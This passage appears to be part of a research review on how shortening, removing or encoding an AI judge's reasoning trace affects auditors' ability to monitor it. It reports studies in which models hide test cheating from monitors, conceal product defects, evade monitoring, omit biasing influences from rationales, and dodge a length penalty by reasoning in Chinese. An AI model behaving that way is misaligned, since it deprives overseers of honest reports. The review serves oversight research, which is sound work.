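Comparing effort settings on the same tasks is better evidence, but raising the effort changes more than the length. A model at high effort solves different problems and misbehaves at different rates, and each evaluation scores only the cases where the relevant behaviour occurred. The process evaluations, for instance, count only correct answers. At higher effort, these include answers to harder problems, where the model is more likely to need the written steps. The results therefore show that a higher effort setting tends to improve monitorability, but not that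 adding words to a given trace would.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a counterexample. DiffusionGemma is a relative of Google's Gemma that refines a block of text in several passes instead of writing one token after another. On the public part of OpenAI's suite, it reasoned more briefly than the ordinary Gemma in every evaluation and was about as monitorable. This shows that a shorter trace can be as informative, although it is not a clean test of length either, because the two models produce text so differently.

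Monitorability can differ between models even when their outputs are the same length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to passages quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the decrease, and a token budget that leaves enough reasoning to monitor in one model may not leave enough in its successor.

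Researchers can also test whether a single model's reasoning traces are unusually short when they do not mention something that influenced the answer. This line of work goes back to *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues. They gave models questions with hints, identified cases where the hint had affected the answer, and found that the trace often did not acknowledge it. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise it, training models for correct answers made their traces more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

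*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined trace length in cases where open-weight models acknowledge a hint in the trace but leave it out of the answer shown to the user. These traces were about as long as the others, and a comparison within each of ten models found no significant difference. The kind of hint mattered far more, with omission rates ranging from 39% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion to 72% for hints about consistency. Traces that never mention the hint are a different failure, and their length might follow another pattern.

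Models can acknowledge hints far more often in their reasoning traces than in their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up to the Anthropic study, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 98% and 5%. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but the direction is hard to doubt. If evaluators behave the same way, a developer who stores only the rationale could lose nearly all the acknowledgements, however long the trace was.

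### Training models to write less

Lewis-Lim and colleagues isolated the effect of length pressure by applying it directly while training Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems, then measuring what changed. They used the three rewards described earlier: ThinkPrune's fixed cut-off, L1's target length and the group length penalty. They tested L1 at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 combinations of model and setting.

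The first experiment tested whether traces still revealed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model gave advice on a decision after seeing evidence of the user's views, which was sometimes indirect, such as chat messages or browsing history. Training had shortened some traces by up to 70%, but no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on g-mean². Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile and connected the answer to it.

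The results on medical questions were more worrying. The researchers added a sentence in favour of a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three with the 512-token budget lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The influence became harder to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the added sentence. Under the tightest budget, the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. In one case, the sentence said that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine, although the right drug was dantrolene. The original model named that sentence as its reason, while the compressed model gave the same wrong answer with a clinical argument. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached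 on medical grounds, which happened in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. An auditor would probably find this harder to spot than an omission, because the trace appears complete.

Trace length after training predicted the damage poorly. Olmo3-7B under the tightest budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. How much the training had shortened a model's traces predicted the damage better, with a correlation of 0.68. A developer therefore can't rely on a general minimum, such as 500 tokens, and would have to compare each evaluator with its uncompressed version.

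Faithfulness fell more often than monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' faithfulness score, based on predicting answers to related questions, fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a 1,000-token budget, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for diabetic readings, about half for prediabetic ones and a quarter for normal ones. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor, and its faithfulness score on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

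An auditor who read one of those traces would find a sensible, clearly stated rule and no sign that the model follows it unreliably. Running the same case ten times would expose the problem without anyone reading the traces. Shorter reasoning need not cause this problem, since the group length penalty made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

These results fit the view that a moderate cut in length mostly removes repetition. They count against the prediction that even light pressure to be brief will remove admissions and leave everything else intact. But the models had learned brevity on maths problems that contained no biasing suggestions, so the training never directly penalised admissions. A judge trained with a length penalty on real judging tasks would encounter biases throughout its training, and would get a slightly higher reward each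 time it left out an admission. The maths experiments may therefore understate the risk.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise two other studies with different results. Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed in toy tasks that penalising traces above a set length reduces monitorability. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from penalising the number of words, although their models learned to get round the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This may have worked because Chinese does not put spaces between words. An auditor who read only English could not have read the trace, even though the measured word count fell.

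### Shorter reasoning and safe behaviour

Compression can also change what a model does. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed models with their uncompressed originals. One of its tests, HarmBench, used 400 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and counted a response as accurate if the model refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

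| Version of Qwen3-8B | HarmBench accuracy | Mean output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 68.8% | 682 |
| L1, exact target | 58.8% | 553 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0% | 505 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 |
| DPO variant | 65.0% | 648 |
| "Be concise" prompt | 63.0% | 880 |

TokenSkip removes individual tokens from the reasoning. The DPO variant, Zeng and colleagues' own method, trains the model on pairs of responses where the preferred one is both shorter and better. On ordinary reasoning tests, it shortened traces by 19% and left accuracy about the same.

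Output length does not explain the pattern. TokenSkip produced the shortest outputs and lost 3.5 points, while L1 lost 10 or more at similar lengths. The prompt "Be concise." made outputs 29% longer on this benchmark and still lowered the score by nearly six points. The outputs may have grown longer because refusals are short and the model refused less often. For another model, merging in a second model's parameters cut the average output from 1,378 tokens to 224, and accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.2%.

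Zeng and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Training for brevity may overwrite parameters that earlier safety training had set, or a model may need the longer reasoning to identify a request as harmful. Neither mechanism explains the effect of the prompt, which changed no parameters and did not shorten the outputs. The smaller differences may also be partly chance. TokenSkip's drop was 14 prompts out of 400, each model answered each prompt once, and a single automated judge graded the replies to harmful requests. L1's drop of about 40 prompts is harder to attribute to chance, and L1 also raised the model's completion of harmful tasks from 56% to 62% in a separate test of agents.

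HarmBench measures behaviour, not auditability. A model may explain its reasoning fully while wrongly answering a dangerous request, or refuse without giving a usable reason. Developers who shorten an evaluator's reasoning and then check only its knowledge or reasoning scores could miss a loss of safety. L1 improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test by two points but made the model less safe.

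### Training for monitorability

If length pressure damages traces, further training might repair them. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first created the damage by training GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a length penalty. The penalty applied to responses longer than their group's median, and only when every response in the group was correct. On a harder set of science questions, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24. The average grade, which combines coverage and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, fell only from 3.79 to 3.48. Two thirds of the sentences had therefore done rather little to help a reader follow the answer.

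To repair the traces, Anwar and colleagues build on their earlier reward, which favors traces that make the output more predictable than the model's other traces do. For a one-token answer, the reward is log(p/q), where p is the answer's probability after its own trace and q is its average probability after all the traces. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the reward is about 0.59.

The new version concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model if the same trace starts leading to different answers, which discourages the model from developing a code that only it can interpret. Neither part uses a monitor's verdicts, so training doesn't reward the model for fooling a particular monitor.

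On the compressed model, this recovered 56% of the lost grade and gave up only a fifth of the token savings. On maths problems, it recovered 24% and gave up more than a quarter. Simply rewarding the model for longer traces was competitive here, which suggests that compression had removed some ordinary explanation that returns when the model writes more.

Results differed for other kinds of damage. Anwar and colleagues also worked with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor, and with a customer-support model that concealed product defects. In a third group of experiments, they started from an ordinary model and used three benchmarks, including HarmBench, to measure how well a monitor could predict from part of a trace whether the final answer would be safe.

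| Setting | Trace length before and after (tokens) | Monitor's result before and after | Result with a reward for length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 53 → 237 | 1.4% → 37.4% of cheats caught | 3.9%, at 233 tokens |
| Customer support | 124 → 122 | 39.5% → 93.1% of false denials caught | 38.8%, at 374 tokens |
| Safety (HarmBench) | 482 → 429 | 63.8% → 74.6% balanced accuracy | 58.6%, at 499 tokens |

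Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe outcomes. In the programming experiment, two sets of traces had almost the same average length, but the monitor caught nearly ten times as many cheats with one set as with the other. In customer support, tripling the length of the traces did not improve monitoring. The HarmBench comparison is weaker evidence about length, because the experiment limited thinking to 500 tokens and the original traces were already close to that limit.

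Part of the improvement came from a drop in cheating, from 86% of programs to 27%, and the remaining cheats may have been easier to spot. Still, the length-only models in the first two settings are about the closest this research comes to testing length alone, and their results show that a model that conceals something does not reveal it just because it writes more.

### From models being watched to models doing the watching

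An evaluator's actions reveal less than an agent's. A monitor that sees an agent delete a test file can infer a good deal without reading its reasoning, but one that sees a judge output "A" learns only the verdict. OpenAI got weak results from monitoring actions alone, and monitoring bare verdicts would probably work even less well. Removing a judge's reasoning trace should therefore hinder an auditor more than removing an agent's.

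Scruples is perhaps the task in OpenAI's suite that is closest to judging. The model reads an account, chooses between a few possible verdicts and may lean towards the user. OpenAI describes monitorability on this task as very low, although most of its models are fairly monitorable overall. The high monitorability scores on maths and physics problems are therefore a poor guide to what a judge's trace would reveal.

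Newer models may widen that difference. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitoring in tests that mostly instructed it to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Many evaluator verdicts need little reasoning, such as choosing between two short answers or ruling on a single command.

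The monitors in these experiments also had an easier task than most auditors. Guan and colleagues told their monitor which influence to look for, and it could read every trace at high effort. Someone reviewing an evaluator's records has to think of the lawyer's label before looking for it, and may have ten seconds for each case. A long trace that scores well with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor could still be of little use to that person.

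## Experiments that shorten or remove a judge's reasoning

How much an auditor can learn from a judge's written reasoning depends partly on whether the judge needed that reasoning to reach its verdict. The simplest test is to remove the reasoning and see whether the verdicts get worse. Guan and colleagues found that monitors do better at higher reasoning effort, and so do some judges, but not all. None of the studies below measured how many errors reviewers found in the judges' records, so the results are only indirect evidence about auditing.

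### Turning thinking off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. The models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a thinking mode that users can turn off. The judges chose between two answers to each question in RewardBench, where one answer is known to be better. Each judge was given every pair in both orders, so always picking the first answer would not help. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

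| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking barely improved the 4B judge's score on ordinary conversations. It added about 19 points on both Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, and Reasoning, which covers maths and programming. Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging without it. Putting seven solved examples in the non-thinking judge's prompt took about eight times as much, and raised its average score by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for thinking.

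Even with thinking, the smallest model stayed below the 50% expected from guessing on Chat Hard and Safety. However, 7% of its Chat Hard verdicts with thinking were not in the required format. If those counted as errors, the rest were right about half the time.

Safety judgments gained less from thinking than from a rubric, a list of criteria in the prompt. The 4B judge scored 95.3% on Safety with a rubric and no thinking, against 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. For the 1.7B judge, the scores were 84.5% and 71.7%. The safety rubrics describe what a proper refusal contains and penalise needless refusals, so they supply much of what a judge might otherwise work out in its trace. They also show an auditor which standard the judge should have applied, but not whether the judge applied it.

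The 4B judge was also harder to mislead with thinking enabled. Jayarao and colleagues altered the questions in ways that should not change the verdict and counted how often it stayed the same. When they swapped the order of the answers, 83.4% of verdicts stayed the same without thinking and 91.3% with it. When they padded the worse answer, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%.

In the test closest to the lawyer's label, Jayarao and colleagues attributed an answer to ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert. Thinking raised consistency only slightly overall, from 91.2% to 93.2%, and lowered it on Chat Hard, from 85.7% to 83.7%. A developer who turns thinking off may therefore get somewhat more biased verdicts and lose the text in which the bias might have shown. The researchers counted how often verdicts changed but not how often the reasoning traces mentioned the attribution, so it is unknown how often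 the traces would have revealed the bias.

### Removing only the explanation

A judge can also explain its verdict in its answer, outside any thinking mode. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) usually prompt the judge to explain and then choose one answer or declare a tie, but they also use a prompt that requests only the verdict.

The experiment used 650 questions with six answers to each, and 13 judges compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the hard set. The method measures instability, the share of pairs on which a judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped, without using labels for the right answer. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first scores 1. The table gives the scores of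 six judges with an explanation and then without.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 → 0.364 | 0.573 → 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 → 0.180 | 0.413 → 0.649 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 → 0.129 | 0.388 → 0.386 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 → 0.152 | 0.502 → 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 → 0.129 | 0.467 → 0.349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 → 0.082 | 0.250 → 0.244 |

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation and that some of the strongest can do without it. The results fit this conclusion only loosely, since on the hard set Qwen3-30B lost far more consistency than the much smaller Qwen3-4B, and GPT-4o-mini improved even though it had been the second least consistent judge.

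Gemini 2.5 Pro may have stayed stable because it is a thinking model. The shorter prompt probably removed only the explanation it displayed and left its hidden reasoning in place. That can't explain why instability fell by a quarter in DeepSeek-V3, which is not a thinking model.

Explaining its verdicts could make a judge less consistent if it finds a different reason each time. Feng and colleagues suspect that judges shift their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair, which cut instability by 16.1%. Raising the reasoning effort of another model, gpt-oss-120b, helped only slightly. Such a rubric is short and applies to all 30 verdicts on a question, so an auditor could read it once, then look for verdicts that depart from it.

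A judge that always ranks the lawyer's summary first is perfectly consistent but may still be wrong. Inconsistency, however, does set a minimum on errors. For each question, Feng and colleagues also count the fewest of the judge's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with explanations, this count averaged 4.1 on the hard set, so at least 14% of its verdicts there were wrong, if the answers have a true ranking. On questions with known right answers, less consistent judges also tended to make more errors (a rank correlation of about 0.9).

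A developer can also let a judge reason without keeping a record of the reasoning. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes judges that reason at low or medium effort and output only a score. Medium effort may improve the score, but at either setting an auditor sees only the score unless the developer also stores the reasoning trace.

### Putting a budget on the trace

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between listed options and give each a probability, for jobs such as checking an agent's tool calls. Their AutoThink models first answer without writing any reasoning. If the top option has a probability of at least 0.9, that answer stands. Otherwise, the model writes a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens and answers again.

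During the last stage of training, the reward for a trace is

*S*(after) − *S*(before) − 0.0001 × max(0, length − budget),

where *S* scores the model's probabilities against the right answer. A trace 1,000 tokens over the budget loses 0.1. As with ThinkPrune's limit, a trace under the budget loses nothing.

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect on 2,986 held-out questions like those in training and on DecisionPivot, a set made up mostly of pairs of cases that differ only in one detail, which changes the right answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it decides both cases correctly, so a model that overlooks the detail always fails. The 4B model's results were as follows.

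| Training of the 4B model | Mean trace on held-out questions (tokens) | Held-out accuracy | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

The 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the traces and lowered accuracy on the pairs by 7.5 points, but accuracy on the held-out questions did not fall. A developer who tested the shortened reasoning only on familiar questions would have missed this drop.

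The losses were on long computations, as the argument from necessary steps predicts. Under the 2,048-token budget, the 4B model gained 2.5 points on DecisionPivot cases where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens and lost 5.9 points on cases where it had used 2,048 to 4,095.

The penalty helped the 9B model. Before this stage, more than half of its traces on DecisionPivot hit the 4,096-token limit. Zhuang and colleagues link this to repetitive loops, which would be of little use to an auditor. A 2,048-token budget cut the model's mean trace on the held-out questions from 2,494 tokens to 601 and raised its pair accuracy from 53.3% to 61.1%.

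The 27B model showed no clear change, going from 87.2% to 86.9% on the pairs. But its budget was 3,072 tokens and its traces averaged only about 300, so the penalty rarely applied. Zhuang and colleagues tried the 512-token budget only on the 4B model, so these results do not show that large judges can tolerate a tight budget.

Harsher length penalties have done more damage to models that answer questions. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that rewarding the shortest trace reduced a model's reasoning to zero. A reward that pushed traces towards a target length from both above and below cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, as Zhuang and colleagues did. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty on every token shortened a 1B model's answers to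 school maths problems from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

### What selective reasoning leaves in the log

One DecisionPivot case shows how useful a short trace can be. A company policy says that a request to export data under a legal hold must go to a human reviewer unless the export has fewer than 100 records. Given a request for 8 records, the 27B model favours escalation without reasoning, with a probability of 0.57. It then writes 159 tokens in clipped, ungrammatical English, going through the rules by number, finds the exception and switches to approval. An auditor could check every step against the policy in about a minute.

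On the 7,800 DecisionPivot cases, the same model answered 39% directly, with 96% accuracy. It reasoned about the rest, which raised its accuracy on them from 57% to 93%. It therefore made about 120 errors without a reasoning trace and 330 with one, so roughly a quarter of its errors have no written reasoning. The model was confident and wrong in these cases, and an auditor who samples from the written traces will never see them.

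Even where a reasoning trace exists, it may support the opposite verdict. AutoThink's final probabilities give a weight of 0.75 to the answer after reasoning and 0.25 to the answer before it. Suppose the model first gives "deny" 0.89 and "approve" 0.11, then gives "approve" 0.60 after reasoning. The final probability of "deny" is 0.25 × 0.89 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.52, so the model denies the request even though the logged reasoning favors approving it. An auditor would need both sets of probabilities to understand the denial. Zhuang and colleagues chose these weights because they gave the best or nearly the best probabilities on held-out questions. On DecisionPivot, the 9B model would have done slightly better using only the answer after reasoning (61.5% of pairs, against 59.9% with the weighted probabilities).

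### Replacing the text with vectors

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, went further and built a judge, LatentGRM, that writes no assessment. They started from 35,612 written assessments, averaging 773 tokens. Each one goes through a rubric criterion by criterion for two answers, comments on how each answer does, and then picks a winner. Some also mark criteria explicitly as met or not met. The training works like this:

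1. A program cuts each assessment into chunks of 4 to 16 tokens, eight on average. It prefers to cut at the end of a sentence or clause, so a unit such as "Criterion 4 [Principle]: Met." stays whole.
2. For each chunk, one copy of the model, the encoder, reads the case and the assessment up to the end of that chunk. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program keeps the ten most probable and rescales them to add up to 1.
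3. Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The average of the ten embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, replaces the chunk. With just two tokens, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 2), the mixture would be (0.7, 0.6), which is the embedding of neither.
4. Another copy, the decoder, sees the case and the mixtures so far and learns to write out the rest of the assessment and the verdict. This pushes the encoder to keep whatever the rest depends on.
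5. The judge starts from the decoder and learns to produce the mixtures itself from the case alone. It feeds each mixture back in as its next input, and when it has finished, it outputs "Response A" or "Response B".

Yuan and colleagues compared this judge with a text judge they trained on the same records from the same 8B model, taking a majority vote over five runs. Over eight tests, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% and the text judge 68.1%. Nearly all the difference comes from the Focus test, where LatentGRM scored 87.5% and the text judge 81.1%. On the other seven tests, both averaged 66.3%.

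LatentGRM took about a ninth as many steps as the text judge and ran six to seven times faster. On 716 pairs of chat answers, the text judge wrote 660 tokens per run and needed 540 seconds in all, while LatentGRM took 74 steps per run and needed 88 seconds. When Yuan and colleagues forced both judges to produce 50 steps per case, the two took almost exactly the same time, so the saving comes entirely from the shorter sequence.

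An appendix compares these judges with a third, which Yuan and colleagues trained on the same records to give the verdict directly, without reasoning in text or vectors. The averages below cover four of the tests, including Chat Hard.

| 8B judge | Average, one vote | Average, five votes | Chat Hard, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.8% | 71.8% | 67.4% |
| Text assessment | 67.4% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
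| Vectors (LatentGRM) | 70.4% | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Writing hundreds of tokens of assessment raised the average by 0.3 points with five votes, but with one vote the judge that wrote nothing scored more than two points higher. The gain from writing was larger on Chat Hard, at three points, but still far less than the 19 points that thinking added for Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues trained their direct judge to do without reasoning, whereas Jayarao and colleagues only turned it off. Another is that the judge that wrote assessments had learned to fill in a template, which may help less than thinking freely.

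Auditors should be careful about treating a judge's written assessment as the basis for its verdict. A judge that writes 660 tokens of criteria and justifications appears to derive its verdict from them, but a model with the same starting point and training cases does nearly as well without writing them. The judge's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it uses what it writes, though it may.

### Can an auditor read the vectors?

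LatentGRM's vectors would be useless to an auditor on their own, so Yuan and colleagues built an interpreter, a separate model that turns a saved sequence of vectors back into a written assessment. The judge reaches its verdict without the interpreter, and the reported times exclude it. Interpreting a verdict takes about as many steps as writing the assessment would have. If an auditor had one verdict in twenty interpreted, the average would rise from about 74 steps per verdict to 107, still far below the 660 for written assessments.

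Yuan and colleagues tested how much the interpreter gets from the vectors by training another copy that receives only the request, the rubric and the two answers. They compared both interpreters' outputs with the original assessments in the 607 of 3,298 test records that explicitly mark at least one criterion as met, partly met or not met. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for these three markings, and ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording.

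| Measure | Case only | Case and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Markings of criteria (macro-F1) | 40.2 | 98.9 |
| Records with every marking right | 18.6% | 94.0% |
| Similarity of the reasons given | 56.4 | 74.7 |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | 63.4 | 79.2 |

The vectors clearly contain the markings but contain the reasons less completely, which matters because an auditor checks the reasons against the answers. The case-only results show why such reconstructions need to be read with caution. A model that sees only the case, and none of the judge's computation, writes an assessment that is worded much like the original and would look entirely normal in a log, but it gets all the markings right less than a fifth of the time.

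The 98.9 score also comes from an easier problem than an auditor's. In this test, the encoder produced the vectors from a written assessment, and the interpreter had to recover that text. When LatentGRM judges a new case, it produces its own vectors without a written assessment, so nobody can check the interpreter's account against an original. The score shows that the format can hold a full set of criterion markings, but not that the judge's own vectors hold the markings behind its verdict.

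To gather evidence about the judge's own vectors, Yuan and colleagues took 398 pairs of answers and rewrote a single criterion to favour a particular answer. For a question about who created Superman, a criterion asking for concision became one asking for enriching detail. By the end of the sequence, the edit had raised the log-odds of the favoured answer by 4.58 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 100. A rewording that kept the meaning had a much smaller effect.

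They then restored the original rubric in the prompt but replayed the vectors from the edited version. The shift was still 2.75, enough to multiply the odds by about 16. The vectors therefore carry the influence of a criterion and affect the verdict. This is better causal evidence than is available for most written traces. But it is an average over known edits, so it doesn't show which criterion decided a single disputed verdict, which is what an auditor would want to know.

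The other experiment used the interpreter's text as feedback. A separate model revised 240 answers and fixed 80.5% of their failings with the interpreted feedback, 78.7% with the text judge's assessment and 54.1% with no feedback. This suggests that the interpreter's text is useful, but the interpreter receives the rubric and the answers as well as the vectors, while the revising model was not given the rubric. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the interpreter's reading of the case rather than the vectors. The experiment did not test feedback from the case-only copy, which would have settled this. Inserting the vectors directly, without the interpreter, raised the repair rate to 63.3%, so they contain some usable feedback.

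Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter sees only the ten most probable tokens at each step and that their chunking method may lose important evidence. They also include a faulty reconstruction of an assessment, for a question about how many ways the letters of MADAM can be arranged. The answer is 30, but the response being assessed gives the right formula and arrives at 60. The original assessment marks the criterion about applying the formula as not met. The reconstruction first marks it as met, because the response states the formula correctly, and later describes the calculation as wrong. An attentive reader could catch that contradiction, but a changed marking with a matching reason would be much harder to notice.

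### Equal accuracy, different errors

Replacing the text judge with an equally accurate but cheaper one leaves the number of wrong verdicts about the same, at least on cases like those in the test, but the errors may fall on different cases. Two judges that are each right on 70 of 100 pairs could make the same 30 errors, or they could have no errors in common and disagree on 60 pairs. If an auditor has spent months learning where the text judge goes wrong, that knowledge may not apply to its replacement.

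A judge's accuracy also doesn't show how long its errors take to find. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers who compared pairs of answers from scratch, which took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard set. At the slower rate, a reviewer would need more than 17 hours to rejudge 100 verdicts given without reasoning and find 30 errors. A written assessment might cut that time, or it might lead the reviewer to accept a wrong verdict.

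An auditor who has only a judge's verdicts can rerun the judge with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how many errors this would find. On Chat Hard, the 4B judge without thinking was wrong on about 40% of pairs. Rerunning every pair with thinking would change 26% of the verdicts, and 85% of those changes would correct an error. An auditor who checked only the changed verdicts would find 57% of the original errors and miss the other 43%, because the judge makes the same mistake on those pairs in both modes.

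The check works badly in the other direction. When the original judge thinks, its verdict is wrong in only 15% of the cases where its non-thinking mode disagrees, compared with 21% of all cases, so an auditor would find more errors by picking the same number of cases at random.

A judge's probabilities can also help an auditor decide where to look, but their reliability depends on how the developer uses the judge. When Zhuang and colleagues' 9B model gave a response 80–90% confidence, the response was correct 92% of the time. When the model scored 32 responses and kept the best, responses with the same confidence were correct 78% of the time. Picking the highest score favours responses that the judge has overrated, so an auditor who relied on the original figures would skip cases that need review.

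Deleting evidence and running the judge again can show what a verdict depended on, even when there is no reasoning trace to read. With the models' reasoning turned off, Zhuang and colleagues removed a sentence or paragraph that supported the right answer. The probability of that answer fell in 90–97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average depending on the model. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed it by less than 0.015. An auditor who suspects that the lawyer's label influenced the verdict could delete the label and check whether the judge still prefers summary A.

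## Tests of whether judges' stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor can find out whether a label changed a single verdict by deleting the label and running the judge again. Several research teams have run this kind of test on many cases and checked how often the judges' explanations mention the label. The results help show how much useful information shortening can remove, because if an explanation never mentions the real influence, shortening it can't remove that information.

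### Exchanging the labels

In a swap test, researchers attach an irrelevant label to each of two answers and ask the judge to choose between them. They then swap the labels and ask again. The question, the answers and their order stay the same, so a change of verdict must come from the labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer in each pair dated 2025 and the other 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when it was dated 2025, and in 42 pairs when it was dated 1950.

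The difference of 30 percentage points is the verdict shift. It is a net figure, so at least 30 pairs changed. For example, the shift would also be 30 points if 35 verdicts had moved towards the recent date and 5 away from it. In each pair that changed, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one GPT-4o would have given without labels. The dates therefore changed at least 30 of its 200 verdicts. A judge that disclosed every such influence would mention the date in at least 15% of its rationales, but GPT-4o never mentioned it.

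*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label, again with 100 pairs per condition. It used ELI5, a dataset of answers to factual questions from Reddit, and LitBench, a dataset of short stories. The table gives the date-label results for five of the judges. Shifts are in percentage points towards the recent date, and mentions are the share of all rationales that refer to the date.

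| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates more than often enough to account for its shift, provided that the mentions came in the verdicts the dates decided. Its shift on the stories was nearly as large as on factual answers, so the date decided at least 14.5% of its verdicts there. Only 5% of its rationales for the stories mentioned the date, so it disclosed at most about a third of these influences. An auditor who had found this judge candid on factual questions would have been wrong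 to trust its rationales on fiction.

Labels about education produced the same pattern. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 76% of its rationales on factual answers but in 13% on the stories, where its shift towards the supposedly educated author was 74 points, the largest in the study. The result closest to the lawyer's label came from GPT-4o, which favoured answers attributed to an expert over answers of unknown origin by 18 points, without ever mentioning the expert.

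A rationale can also mention a label that had little effect on the verdict. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the log for mentions of the labels would flag nearly half of these verdicts, although the labels had probably changed very few of them.

Marioriyad and colleagues required the judges to give "a brief explanation" and did not test longer ones. Their experiment shows that short rationales often omit a decisive influence, but not whether longer rationales would include it. The models were also old by the time the study appeared, and none of them writes a separate reasoning trace before answering.

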